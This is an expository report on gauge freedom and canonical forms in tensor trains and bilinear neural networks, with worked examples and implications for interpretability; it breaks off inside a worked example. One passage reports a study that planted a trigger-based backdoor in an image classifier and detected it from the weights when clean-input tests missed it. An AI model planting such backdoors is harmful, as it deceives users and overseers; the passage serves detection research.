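# Gauge freedom and canonical forms of matrix product states and tensor trains

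## What are tensor trains, bonds and stacked bilinear layers?

A tensor train, which physicists call a matrix product state (MPS), represents a large array of numbers as a chain of smaller arrays called cores. Neighbouring cores share an index, called a bond, and summing over all the bonds recovers the large array. Because the bonds do not appear in the result, their bases can be chosen freely. Changing the basis of a bond in one core and undoing the change in the next leaves every entry of the large array the same. Neural networks that stack bilinear layers have a similar structure, with the vectors passed between layers in place of the bonds. Researchers want to know what those vectors represent, and whether any choice of basis can reveal it if the basis is arbitrary.

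### Tensors and the singular value decomposition

In this report, a tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index, a matrix has two, and a tensor T(i,j,k) has three. If each of N indices takes d values, the tensor has d^N entries. For example, fifty indices with two values each give about 10^15 entries.

Contracting two tensors means multiplying their entries and summing over an index they share. Matrix multiplication, (AB)(i,j) = Σ_k A(i,k) B(k,j), is a familiar example, and the summed index k does not appear in the result. A tensor network is a collection of tensors with a rule for which indices to sum. In a diagram of the network, each node is a tensor, each line is an index, and a line between two nodes is an index that is summed over.

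An unfolding rearranges a tensor's entries into a matrix by grouping some indices into rows and the rest into columns. Suppose T(i,j,k) is a 2×2×2 tensor with T(1,1,1) = T(2,2,2) = 1 and zeros elsewhere. With i as the row and the pair (j,k) as the column, its unfolding has the rows (1,0,0,0) and (0,0,0,1). The rank of this matrix, which is the number of its linearly independent rows, is 2.

The main tool for matrices of this kind is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors any real matrix as

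M = U S Vᵀ.

U and V have orthonormal columns, the left and right singular vectors. S is diagonal, and its non-negative entries, in descending order, are the singular values. The number of nonzero ones is the rank. For the matrix M with rows (2,1) and (1,2), the singular values are 3 and 1, and the singular vectors on both sides are (1,1)/√2 and (1,−1)/√2. (Left and right vectors coincide here because M is symmetric with positive eigenvalues; in general they differ.)

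The Frobenius norm measures the size of a matrix or tensor as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For M it is √(4+1+1+4) = √10. This equals √(3²+1²) because the squared singular values of a matrix add up to its squared norm. Keeping only the r largest singular values gives the best rank-r approximation in this norm. Schollwöck (2010) bases the compression of matrix product states on this fact in *The density-matrix renormalization group in the age of matrix product states*. The best rank-one approximation of M has 1.5 in every entry, and its distance from M is 1, the singular value left out.

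An isometry is a matrix Q that preserves lengths, or equivalently satisfies QᵀQ = I. Both U and V are isometries. If Q is not square, QQᵀ is not the identity. For example, the column q = (1,1)/√2 satisfies qᵀq = 1, but qqᵀ is the 2×2 matrix with ½ in every entry, which projects the plane onto a line.

### The tensor train

A tensor train gives each entry of a tensor as a product of matrices, one for each index:

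T(i1,...,iN) = A1[i1] A2[i2] ... AN[iN].

The core A2, for example, holds one matrix A2[i2] for every value of i2. The first matrix is a single row and the last is a single column, so the product is a number. The bonds are the row and column indices summed over in the matrix products, and the size of a bond is its bond dimension. If no bond is larger than r, the train has at most about N·d·r² entries, which grows linearly with N, while the number of entries in the full tensor grows exponentially.

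For example, the tensor T(i1,...,iN) = i1 + i2 + ... + iN can be written as a tensor train. If i is the index of each core, the first core can be the row (i, 1), each middle core the matrix with rows (1,0) and (i,1), and the last core the column with entries 1 and i. Multiplying a row (s,1) by a middle core gives (s+i, 1), so each bond carries the sum so far and a constant 1, and each core adds its index to the sum. For fifty indices with two values each, the train has 392 numbers, compared with about 10^15 entries in the full tensor.

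The smallest possible bond dimension for the sum is 2. Cutting the chain at one bond and multiplying out each side gives a matrix P on the left, with a column for each value of the bond, and a matrix Q on the right, with a row for each value. The unfolding of T at the cut equals PQ. If the bond takes r values, PQ has rank at most r, so no train for T can have a bond dimension smaller than the rank of the unfolding at that cut, which is 2 for the sum.

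Schollwöck's construction produces a train that reaches this lower bound at all its bonds at once. It unfolds T with i1 as the row index, takes the SVD, drops the zero singular values and keeps U as the first core. It then reshapes the remaining factor S Vᵀ so that the new bond and i2 together label the rows, takes another SVD and keeps its U as the second core, continuing this way to the end of the chain. Because each U is an isometry, splitting it off does not change the rank of what remains, so every bond dimension equals the rank of the matching unfolding of T. The singular values and vectors of that unfolding are called Schmidt values and Schmidt vectors.

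The construction works for every tensor, but it saves space only when the ranks are small. For a generic tensor, the ranks grow towards the middle of the chain, where they reach d^(N/2). With fifty two-valued indices, that is more than 33 million.

Physicists and numerical mathematicians came to the format in different ways. In physics, according to Schollwöck, the relevant precursor is an exact expression of this form for the AKLT state, a state of a chain of quantum spins named after the initials of its four discoverers. In 1992, Steve White invented the density-matrix renormalization group, still a leading method for simulating such chains, without reference to matrix products. Östlund and Rommer then noticed that one step of White's algorithm had the form of a matrix in a matrix product state, and others found that the whole algorithm searches among such states for the one with the lowest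 energy. Few practitioners paid much attention to the connection until about 2004.

According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026), tensor decompositions began independently in psychometrics and quantum many-body physics, and numerical analysts later restated the formats in their own terms and developed stable algorithms for them. Ivan Oseledets, one of these analysts, named the tensor train. A tensor train is the same object as a matrix product state, but physicists usually use it to find the lowest-energy state of a given system, while numerical analysts usually use it to approximate a given array in a form that takes less storage and computation.

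Physicists also agree that a bond accounts for the correlation between the two halves of a system. The halves are independent if the Schmidt rank at the cut between them is 1, and entangled if it is larger. In *Les Houches Lecture Notes on Tensor Networks*, Vancraeynest-De Cuiper, Wiesiolek and Verstraete (2025) describe the bonds as "virtual" degrees of freedom that model how parts of a system are entangled. They add that symmetries of the whole state appear as symmetries of the individual cores, acting on the bonds, and that physicists classify phases of matter by how the cores can transform. So a bond space can have physical meaning as a whole, but this does not imply that any single coordinate in it does.

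### Bilinear layers and their tensor

An ordinary layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry. The best-known such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers by zero. A bilinear layer has no function of this kind. It forms two linear images of the input x and multiplies them together:

y = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)),

where D, L and R are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This is a gated linear unit, a type of layer common in language models, without its activation function. Writing out the sums gives

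y(k) = Σ_ij B(k,i,j) x(i) x(j), with B(k,i,j) = Σ_h D(k,h) L(h,i) R(h,j).

Each output of the layer is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. The third-order tensor B lists the weights, so it fully determines what the layer computes. The formula for B is a CP decomposition, which is a sum of outer products of vectors. Unlike a tensor train, a CP decomposition has terms that are unique up to their order and scale if the vectors satisfy a known condition.

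Suppose that Lx = x1, Rx = x2 and D = 1. The layer then computes x1·x2, and B has a single nonzero entry, a 1 in position (1,2). A tensor with ½ in positions (1,2) and (2,1) computes the same product. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this to simplify the layer. B takes the same vector x as both inputs, so its antisymmetric part contributes zero, and one can replace B with its average over the two input orders, which is the simplest case of symmetrisation.

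One bilinear layer outputs a polynomial of degree 2 in its input, and each further layer doubles the degree, so L layers reach degree 2^L (L here is a number, not the matrix). Without any change to the input, the stack would produce only terms of exactly that degree. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, therefore append a constant 1 to the input, which allows terms of all lower degrees and also gives the layers bias terms.

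The coefficients of such a polynomial form a single tensor. A three-layer network that Dooms and colleagues trained has internal vectors of 256 dimensions, so the tensor for its three layers would have 256^8 entries for each output, or about 1.8 × 10^19. This tensor does not have to be written out in full. As Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, it splits into the small tensors of the individual layers, joined in a tree where all the tensors from one layer are copies of each other. Each bond between layers in this tree carries the vector that one layer passes to the next, and its basis can be chosen as freely as that of a bond in a tensor train.

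### Why interpretability researchers study them

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network by the computation inside it, and elementwise functions such as ReLU make this difficult. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) attributes the difficulty to the factor by which the function rescales each entry. In a ReLU layer that factor is 0 or 1, and in general we can only find out which by running the layer on the input. A bilinear layer multiplies each entry of Rx by the corresponding entry of Lx, which is a linear function of the input, so we can read from the weights how each pair of input entries contributes to an output.

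This makes it possible to study a network without a sample of inputs. Pearce and colleagues contrast it with the dominant methods, which extract features from a network's activations on a dataset and generally cannot explain how the weights construct them. Tests on a dataset can also miss changes to a network. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image classifier by training it to read any picture containing a small black diamond as the digit 9. Comparing the weight tensors before and after revealed the change, while comparing outputs on clean pictures did not. The method also extends to deep networks, at least in principle. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) argues that a composition of polynomials is again a polynomial, so a stack stays within the class of functions that the algebra can handle.

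This would matter little if bilinear layers performed badly, but the evidence suggests that using them lowers performance by between nothing and a few per cent, depending on the task and on what is held fixed in the comparison.

Sharkey cites Noam Shazeer's 2020 experiments on language models of roughly 120 million parameters, in which bilinear layers did at least as well as ReLU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU, the gated layer that many current models use. Pearce and colleagues found equal loss for equal training time, and marginally higher loss for equal data. Dooms and colleagues put the difference for equal data at 6% lower sample efficiency, and warn that longer training may not make up for it when data is scarce. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes a new activation function intended to match SwiGLU while keeping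 the weight structure that makes bilinear layers easier to interpret.

Dooms and colleagues trained small bilinear and ReLU image classifiers with one to four layers on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. In order of depth, the bilinear stacks reached 83.8%, 84.2%, 85.4% and 86.5% accuracy, and the ReLU networks reached 85.7%, 86.4%, 87.3% and 88.0%. The gap is about two points and does not widen with depth. A purely linear model reached only 23%, so most of the bilinear stacks' accuracy depends on the products in their layers.

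The strongest result is on ImageNet, the standard thousand-class image recognition test. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (Wang, Gregory and Chrysos, 2026) replaced the activation functions in a modern vision architecture with entrywise products. Its convolutional model with 26 million parameters scored 83.9%, compared with 83.0% for the closest conventional model, which has 27 million. At about 57 million parameters, its attention-based model tied with its conventional counterpart at 85.2%. Putting activation functions back in lowered accuracy.

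However, the models run more slowly than conventional ones of the same size. They also need more careful training, because multiplying large numbers gives even larger ones, and this compounds over many layers. They still contain normalisation steps, which divide by a quantity computed from the input, so they are not polynomials. Tensor algebra applies exactly only once these steps are removed. When Wang and colleagues removed them from the 26-million-parameter model, accuracy fell to 82.7%, still close to the comparison figure of 83.0%.

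### What a feature on a bond would be

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" loosely. In Sharkey's account, particular directions in a network's activation space appear, to a first approximation, to have particular computational roles, and features are what these directions represent. Here a feature is a direction, or a subspace of several directions, that represents something the network uses and a person can describe. Let z be the vector that arrives at a bond for a given input, and let v be a direction in the bond space. If v is a feature, then we can learn something nameable about the input from the number v·z, and the rest of the network depends on that number.

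A tensor train that computes i1 + ... + iN can pass the pair (s, 1) along each bond, where s is the sum of the indices so far. The first coordinate is easy to understand, and every later core uses it. A second train, with suitably changed cores, passes (s+1, s−1) instead and produces the same tensor, but each of its coordinates mixes the sum with the constant 1. A reader would still soon spot the running sum with two bond dimensions, but might well miss it with 256.

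Tarasov and colleagues write that the factors of the Tucker decomposition, which attaches a matrix to each index of one central core, are not directly interpretable because the decomposition allows the same kind of basis change as a tensor train. Sharkey describes a similar problem in a single bilinear layer, where the choice of directions will always be "somewhat arbitrary" because linear maps single out no basis. Neither remark rules out interpreting a basis selected by some further rule, provided there is a reason to expect that rule to find features.

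There is reason to doubt that any basis could do so completely. Networks seem able to represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A basis of a two-dimensional bond has two members, so if the network keeps three features there, in directions 120 degrees apart, no basis contains them all. Orthogonal bases are even more restrictive. Pearce and colleagues, who interpret bilinear layers using orthogonal eigenvectors, say an eigenvector isn't guaranteed to have a single meaning, and they expect orthogonality to become a hindrance when many eigenvalues are large.

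A bond may also be the wrong place to look. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) observes that designers choose the boundaries between layers, so these need not coincide with intelligible steps of the computation, which can extend over several layers. The paper requires an explanation to have parts that can be described individually and that together reproduce the behaviour of the whole. By that standard, an explanation must not only name a bond direction but also describe how the next layer combines it with the others. In a bilinear network, we can read this from the next layer's tensor once we have fixed the basis.

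## How much freedom do the internal bonds have?

Take two neighbouring cores of a tensor train, A_k and A_(k+1), and any invertible matrix X whose size matches the bond between them. Replacing A_k by A_k X and A_(k+1) by X⁻¹A_(k+1) leaves their product the same for all values of the outer indices:

(A_k[i_k] X)(X⁻¹ A_(k+1)[i_(k+1)]) = A_k[i_k] A_(k+1)[i_(k+1)].

Physicists call this gauge freedom. Choosing a gauge means choosing one invertible matrix X_k for every bond, as Eisert (2013) explains in *Entanglement and tensor network states*. A middle core A_k then becomes X_(k−1)⁻¹ A_k X_k, while the first and last cores are multiplied by a matrix on one side only. No matrix may act on the outer indices, because they belong to the tensor itself.

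In the train for the sum i1 + ... + iN, the matrix X with rows (1,1) and (1,−1) turns the row (s, 1), which carries the running sum s, into (s+1, s−1). To compensate, the middle core with rows (1,0) and (i,1) becomes a core with rows ½(i+2, i) and ½(−i, 2−i), and the last core becomes the column with entries ½(1+i) and ½(1−i). Multiplying (s+1, s−1) by the new middle core gives (s+i+1, s+i−1), and by the new last core gives s+i. The new cores still give the correct sum, but the addition is much harder to recognise in them.

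X must be invertible, but it need not preserve lengths or angles. Silvi (2011), in *Tensor Networks*, stresses that bond spaces are fictitious, so their geometry does not restrict the gauge. Two directions on a bond that are perpendicular in one gauge can therefore be almost parallel in another.

### Why there is no other freedom

Suppose two trains give the same tensor, and every bond in both has the smallest possible dimension. Cutting both at the same bond gives two factorisations of the same unfolding, M = PQ = P′Q′. If M has rank r, so do all four factors. The columns of P and of P′ are then bases of the same space, so P′ = PX for exactly one invertible X. Then PQ = PXQ′, and because the columns of P are linearly independent, Q′ = X⁻¹Q.

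The same argument at every cut gives one matrix per bond. In *A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors*, Jacobsson (2025) states that two trains with minimal bonds give the same tensor if and only if invertible matrices on the bonds turn one into the other. He adds that Uschmajew and Vandereycken had proved this for hierarchical Tucker decompositions, a family of tree-shaped networks that includes tensor trains.

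If the bonds are not minimal, invertible square matrices cannot always turn one train for a tensor into another. For example, one train for the same sum passes (s, 1, i1) along its bonds, where the third number is a copy of the first index that the last core multiplies by zero. Another train passes (s, 1, 0) and gives the same tensor. From the second bond onwards, no invertible matrix turns one set of rows into the other, because the rows (s, 1, i1) span three dimensions and the rows (s, 1, 0) span only two.

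Perez-Garcia, Verstraete and colleagues (2006) also cover this case in *Matrix Product State Representations*. They prove that for any train with open ends there are matrices Y_k and Z_k, with Y_k Z_k = 1, such that the cores Y_(k−1) A_k Z_k form the canonical form, a standard train for the same tensor. Multiplying by matrices on the bonds therefore accounts for all the freedom. The matrices need not be square. In the example, Z is the 3×2 matrix with rows (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0), and Y is its transpose. YZ is the 2×2 identity, but ZY is a 3×3 matrix that sets the third coordinate to zero.

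Their proof removes surplus dimensions in two sweeps. A sweep from the right end, using singular value decompositions, drops the directions on each bond that make no difference to the later cores' output. A sweep from the left then drops the directions in which the earlier cores produce nothing. (The theorem does not cover chains that close into a ring, for which Eisert describes normal forms as more involved.)

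Surplus dimensions can mislead interpretation. Anyone who measured the vectors on the bonds of the three-dimensional train would find i1 there and could easily conclude that it is necessary for the computation. Reducing the bond to its minimal dimension would correct this mistake, but choosing a basis carefully would not.

### How many numbers the gauge takes up

Let n_k be the number of values of the k-th index and r_k the dimension of the bond after core k, with r_0 = r_N = 1. The cores have Σ r_(k−1) n_k r_k entries in total, and the matrices that can act on the bonds have Σ r_k². *High-dimensional extreme eigenvalue problems* (2026) gives the difference,

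Σ r_(k−1) n_k r_k − Σ r_k²,

as the dimension of the set of tensors with these ranks. The subtraction is exact because, when the bonds are minimal, any change of gauge other than the identity alters at least one core.

A 2×2×2 tensor with two bonds of size 2 is the smallest interesting case. Its cores have 4, 8 and 4 entries, for a total of 16 parameters. Each bond's gauge matrix has 4 entries, so gauge freedom accounts for 8 of the 16 parameters. The remaining 8 equal the number of entries in the tensor.

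The train for the sum of fifty two-valued indices has 392 core entries and 49 bonds of size 2. Gauge freedom accounts for 196 of those entries, or half. In a long chain whose bonds all have dimension r, each core has d·r² entries and each bond matrix has r², so gauge freedom accounts for roughly 1/d of the entries. This is a large share of what we store, so the individual entries of a core partly reflect an arbitrary choice.

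### The wires of a bilinear stack

A bilinear stack usually starts with a learned matrix E, the embedding, which maps the input x to the first internal vector Ex. Next come layers that map a vector z to D((Lz) ⊙ (Rz)), and a final matrix U, the unembedding, produces the output. The coordinates of x might be pixel brightnesses, and those of the output might be scores for the ten digits. The input and output indices are outer indices, and their bases are fixed.

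Between E and the first layer, any invertible matrix X may be inserted. E becomes XE, and the matrices L and R of that layer become LX⁻¹ and RX⁻¹. The same works between two layers. If D belongs to the lower layer and L and R to the upper one, then D becomes XD, and

(LX⁻¹)(XD) = LD, (RX⁻¹)(XD) = RD.

At the top, D becomes XD and U becomes UX⁻¹. With vectors of 256 dimensions, each of these matrices has 65,536 free entries.

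The three-layer classifier that Dooms and colleagues trained has four internal bonds. The tree form of the network repeats them, giving 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 bonds. A general tree of this shape would allow a different matrix on each bond. Here the copies of a layer's core stay identical only if all copies of a bond receive the same matrix, which leaves four independent matrices.

The hidden index inside a layer is different because it joins L, R and D at a single point, where the layer multiplies each entry of Lx by the matching entry of Rx. Suppose Lx and Rx have two entries each, and we rotate both by 45 degrees before multiplying, which sends (u, v) to (u−v, u+v)/√2.

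- If Lx = Rx = (1,0), the original product is (1,0). Both rotated vectors are (1,1)/√2, and their product is (½,½).
- If Lx = Rx = (0,1), the original product is (0,1). Both rotated vectors are (−1,1)/√2, and their product is again (½,½).

The rotation has made two different results equal, so no choice of D can separate them afterwards.

We can reorder the rows of L, the rows of R and the columns of D in the same way without changing the layer's output. We can also rescale them if the three factors for each hidden entry multiply to 1. For example, we can double a row of L, triple the matching row of R and divide the matching column of D by six. The entrywise product can be written as a third-order "unit tensor", with ones where all three indices agree and zeros elsewhere, and *Geometric Complexity Theory and Tensor Rank* (2010) proves that only these permutations and rescalings preserve it.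 A layer with 256 hidden entries therefore has 512 continuous degrees of freedom on its hidden index, in addition to the permutations.

*Decompositions*, a chapter of an online book on interpretability, says that a matrix and its inverse can be inserted at any wire. This is true of the hidden index if the unit tensor is allowed to change too. The whole tensor then stays the same, but the layer no longer multiplies entry by entry, so it is not a bilinear layer in the usual form.

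The layers in Dooms and colleagues' network have an L and an R but no D, and each product goes straight to the next layer. In that form, the bond above a layer is also a hidden index, so it allows only permutations and rescalings. To insert a general X there, we must either give the layer a matrix D = X or store the layer as a full third-order tensor, as Dooms and colleagues do when they change the basis. Neither option changes the function. A bond's freedom therefore depends on whether we want to preserve only the function or also the form in which the network was trained.

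Reordering and rescaling the hidden entries may also not give all the ways to write a given layer. Jacobsson quotes Kruskal's theorem, which gives a condition under which the decomposition of the layer's tensor into L, R and D is unique up to order and scale. With r hidden entries, the condition is 2r + 2 ≤ k1 + k2 + k3, where k1 is the largest number such that any k1 rows of L are linearly independent, and k2 and k3 are the same for the rows of R and the columns of D. The image classifier in Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues has internal vectors of 128 dimensions and 256 hidden entries, so the left side is 514 and the right side is at most 384. The condition fails, so the theorem does not rule out quite different matrices with the same tensor.

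### Residual connections and normalisation

Most large networks have residual connections, which add the input of each layer to its output:

z_(l+1) = z_l + F_l(z_l).

The vector that runs through all the layers is called the residual stream. If z_l changes to Xz_l, the sum z_(l+1) = z_l + F_l(z_l) changes to Xz_(l+1) only if F_l(z_l) changes to XF_l(z_l). The same matrix X therefore applies to the whole stream. *ARO* (2026) gives the rule for transformers, the standard architecture of language models, when X is a rotation R. Every matrix that adds to the stream gains a factor R, and every matrix that takes the stream as input gains a factor Rᵀ. *GradMetaNet* (2025) describes the same constraint for permutations.

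This restriction also concerns the form of the network. A bilinear layer with a constant 1 appended to its input can include the residual connection in its own tensor, since z(k) is the product of z(k) and 1. Each bond can then have its own matrix again, but the connection becomes X_(l+1)X_l⁻¹, an ordinary matrix instead of a plain addition.

Normalisation restricts the shared matrix further. Root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm) divides a vector z of d entries by ‖z‖/√d. Rotations and reflections do not change ‖z‖, so we can apply them before or after this step with the same result. Other matrices change the length of some vectors. For example, if X doubles the first of two coordinates, it turns (1,0) into (2,0) and leaves (0,1) alone. RMSNorm then gives both vectors the length √2, so applying X⁻¹ afterwards gives the correct result for (0,1) but half the correct result for (1,0). Apart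 from a common scale, which the division cancels, only orthogonal matrices remain.

In practice, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that every orthogonal matrix is allowed if we merge the gains into the next weight matrices, but only permutations with sign changes are allowed if we leave the gains in place, because a general rotation would mix coordinates that have different gains. The restriction holds when no two coordinates have the same gains in every normalisation step, and Sweeney found no such pair in five public language models.

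LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. In Sweeney's analysis, this rules out changing the signs of coordinates separately, leaving only permutations and a sign flip of the entire vector. But *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites LayerNorm as RMSNorm with a centring matrix that the neighbouring layers can absorb, so orthogonal matrices are allowed again.

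For a network with four internal bonds of 256 dimensions, the freedom that preserves each form is as follows, leaving aside the common scale under RMSNorm:

| Network | Allowed change of basis | Continuous parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No residual stream or normalisation | a separate invertible matrix on each bond | 262,144 |
| Residual stream only | one shared invertible matrix | 65,536 |
| Residual stream and RMSNorm, gains merged | one shared orthogonal matrix | 32,640 |
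| Residual stream and RMSNorm, distinct gains kept | one shared signed permutation | 0 |

Even the last row leaves some ambiguity. Sweeney applied random permitted relabellings to seven models, and their outputs changed by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed the outputs by 105.8. In another test, the relabelling preserved the effect of steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour, but the ten largest coordinates before and after had none in common. A claim about "coordinate 17" of such a model therefore means little without the basis.

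The network of Dooms and colleagues belongs in the first row if we store its layers as full tensors. Their paper describes no residual stream, and the network's normalisation divides by an average that becomes constant after training, so we can merge that constant into a neighbouring matrix.

### When the architecture fixes the basis

By contrast, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that their models have a fixed gauge because the input and output bases are fixed, the products are entrywise, and a residual stream carries the input basis through the layers.

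This holds for a network whose residual stream starts from the raw input. The first vector in the stream is then x itself, with one coordinate per pixel, so X must leave every x unchanged and is therefore the identity. The stream keeps the pixel basis in every later layer, and the only freedom left is to permute and rescale the hidden indices.

It does not hold for a network with a learned embedding, because the stream then starts from Ex, and XE is as good an embedding as E. The pixel basis is still fixed, but it does not constrain the basis of the stream, because E maps one space to the other. The language model in the same paper has a learned embedding of 4,096 tokens in 256 dimensions and a separately trained unembedding. Even with a residual stream through both of its layers, we could rotate all 256 dimensions, adjust the weights to match, and get the same predictions. Some models use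 the transpose of the embedding as their unembedding. EᵀX⁻¹ must then equal (XE)ᵀ = EᵀXᵀ, so if E has full rank, X must be orthogonal, but it can be any orthogonal matrix.

An entrywise product fixes the basis of a bond, up to the order and scale of the basis vectors, only where its output goes directly onto the bond, as in the layers without D. A matrix D between the product and the bond removes this restriction on the basis.

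Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues add that the gauge matters only when analysing the tensors of individual layers. Their measure of similarity between networks depends on the whole tensor, so it is the same in every gauge. Interpreting a direction on a bond does involve individual layers, so it requires choosing a gauge.

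## How do the canonical forms remove this freedom, and what do they leave?

Canonical forms use the geometry of the outer indices, whose bases are fixed, because the bond spaces have no geometry of their own. Let P_k and Q_k be the matrices we get by cutting the chain after core k and multiplying out each side, so that P_kQ_k is the unfolding M_k of T at that cut. Each column of P_k is indexed by the outer indices i1 to ik, so it has a definite length and makes definite angles with the other columns. The same is true of the rows of Q_k.

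A change of gauge turns P_k into P_k X and Q_k into X⁻¹Q_k. The canonical forms restrict X by requiring P_k to have orthonormal columns, Q_k to have orthonormal rows, or both, with a diagonal matrix between them.

### Left-canonical, right-canonical and mixed forms

A train is left-canonical if every core except the last satisfies

Σ_i A_k[i]ᵀ A_k[i] = I.

(For complex tensors, the conjugate transpose replaces the transpose here and below.) The condition means that stacking the matrices A_k[i] for all i on top of each other gives a tall matrix that is an isometry. The repeated SVDs that produced a train with minimal bonds also make it left-canonical, since each core except the last is a reshaped U.

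A condition on single cores is enough to control the whole left side of any cut. P_k consists of the products P_(k−1) A_k[i], so

P_kᵀ P_k = Σ_i A_k[i]ᵀ (P_(k−1)ᵀ P_(k−1)) A_k[i].

If the factor in brackets is the identity, the right side is the sum in the canonical condition, so P_kᵀP_k = I. The canonical condition on the first core gives P_1ᵀP_1 = I, and the result follows for each later core by induction. Each column of P_k has d^k entries, but we can guarantee that the columns are orthonormal without writing them out.

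The last core need not satisfy this condition because it carries the norm of T. For that core, the sum equals ‖T‖², which is 1 only if T has norm 1, as quantum states do by convention.

The right-canonical form is the mirror image. Every core except the first satisfies

Σ_i A_k[i] A_k[i]ᵀ = I,

and the rows of each Q_k are orthonormal. A left-canonical train does not usually satisfy this second condition. Schollwöck warns that either form looks very much like a Schmidt decomposition, because it pairs a set of vectors on the left with a set on the right, but in general only one of the two sets is orthonormal.

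In the mixed form, the cores to the left of a chosen centre core satisfy the left condition, those to its right satisfy the right condition, and the centre is unconstrained. *A Riemannian rank-adaptive method for higher-order tensor completion in the tensor-train format* (2024) calls such a train i-orthogonal, where i is the position of the centre. The other cores together preserve lengths, so the norm of the centre core equals the norm of T, and a change of size δ in the centre core changes T by exactly δ. This makes the mixed form the right starting point for compression.

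### The QR sweep

Any train can be brought into left-canonical form by a series of QR decompositions. A QR decomposition writes a tall matrix as a product QR, where Q has orthonormal columns and R is square with zeros below the diagonal. *Tucker Tensor Train Taylor Series* (2026) gives the procedure, called a sweep, which runs along the chain from left to right:

1. Stack the matrices of the first core into one tall matrix and decompose it as QR.
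2. Cut Q back into separate matrices, one for each value of the outer index. These form the new first core.
3. Multiply R into the second core, so that A_2[i] becomes R A_2[i].
4. Stack the matrices of the changed second core, decompose them, and continue in the same way. The last core absorbs the final R and stays as it is.

Each step only moves a factor R across a bond, so T does not change. If R is invertible, the step is a change of gauge with X = R⁻¹, since A_k R⁻¹ = Q. The same sweep from right to left gives the right-canonical form, and sweeping from both ends to the same core gives the mixed form.

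The sweep handles one core at a time, and for bond dimension r the work per core grows as d·r³. Repeated SVDs of the full tensor take far more work. *A Randomized Tensor Train Singular Value Decomposition* (2017) points out that this work grows exponentially with the number of indices. Zeros in the tensor hardly reduce it, because the first SVD usually destroys the sparsity.

An SVD could replace each QR decomposition, with U as the new core and S Vᵀ passed to the right. It takes longer but, as Schollwöck notes, it shows which singular values are zero, so we can remove surplus dimensions from the bond. The standard QR decomposition does not show this.

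### A rotation of every bond remains

Suppose a train is left-canonical and we insert an orthogonal matrix O_k and its transpose on every bond. A middle core A_k becomes O_(k−1)ᵀ A_k O_k. In the sum that defines the left condition, O_(k−1) and its transpose multiply to the identity, which leaves O_kᵀ I O_k = I. The new train is therefore also left-canonical.

With minimal bonds, the only freedom left is the choice of an orthogonal matrix X at each bond. If P and PX both have orthonormal columns, then I = (PX)ᵀPX = XᵀX, so X is orthogonal. *Guaranteed Nonconvex Factorization Approach for Tensor Train Recovery* (2024) states the result for the whole chain and credits it to a 2012 paper by Holtz and colleagues.

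An orthogonal r×r matrix has r(r−1)/2 free parameters, while a general invertible one has r². The left condition therefore removes more than half of the freedom. For the 2×2×2 tensor with two bonds of size 2, it reduces the number of free parameters from eight to two.

This helps interpretation only modestly. Perpendicular directions on the bond now correspond to perpendicular vectors in the outer indices, and equal lengths on the bond correspond to equal lengths outside. But all orthonormal bases of the bond are still equally good. The one QR returns depends on the cores we started from, because its first vector is always parallel to the first column of the stacked matrix.

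### Schmidt vectors and the Gram matrix

To single out one of these bases, we have to look at the other side of the cut. The SVD of the unfolding M_k gives the Schmidt decomposition of T at that cut,

M_k = Σ_a s_a u_a v_aᵀ,

where u_a and v_a are the left and right Schmidt vectors and s_a are the Schmidt values. The basis we want is the one in which the columns of P_k are the vectors u_a.

M_k is usually far too large for an SVD, but a train in left-canonical form makes the calculation small. The Gram matrix of the bond, G_k = Q_k Q_kᵀ, has only r rows and r columns, and we can build it core by core from the right end of the chain:

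G_(k−1) = Σ_i A_k[i] G_k A_k[i]ᵀ, starting from G_N = 1.

Since M_k M_kᵀ = P_k G_k P_kᵀ and the columns of P_k are orthonormal, the eigenvalues of G_k are the squared Schmidt values. Let V be the orthogonal matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors of G_k. The columns of P_k V are then the left Schmidt vectors. We insert V and Vᵀ on the bond and do the same on each of the remaining bonds. The train stays left-canonical throughout.

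Perez-Garcia and colleagues use the same method with left and right exchanged. Of the two sweeps in their proof, the first makes the cores right-canonical and the second diagonalises one Gram matrix after another. Their canonical form satisfies Σ_i A_k[i] A_k[i]ᵀ = I together with

Σ_i A_k[i]ᵀ Λ_(k−1) A_k[i] = Λ_k,

where every Λ_k is diagonal with positive entries that add up to 1. These entries are the squares of the Schmidt values. Many other papers, following the physicist Guifré Vidal, use the letter Λ for the Schmidt values themselves.

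### A worked example

Let e1 = (1,0) and e2 = (0,1), and let

T = e1⊗e1⊗e1 + ½ e2⊗e2⊗e2,

where ⊗ is the outer product. T has only two nonzero entries, T(1,1,1) = 1 and T(2,2,2) = ½. At either cut, the Schmidt values are 1 and ½, and at the first cut the left Schmidt vectors are e1 and e2. The following cores form a train for T:

- A_1[1] = (1,0) and A_1[2] = (0,1).
- A_2[1] is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0, and A_2[2] is the one with entries 0 and 1.
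- A_3[1] is the column with entries 1 and 0, and A_3[2] is the column with entries 0 and ½.

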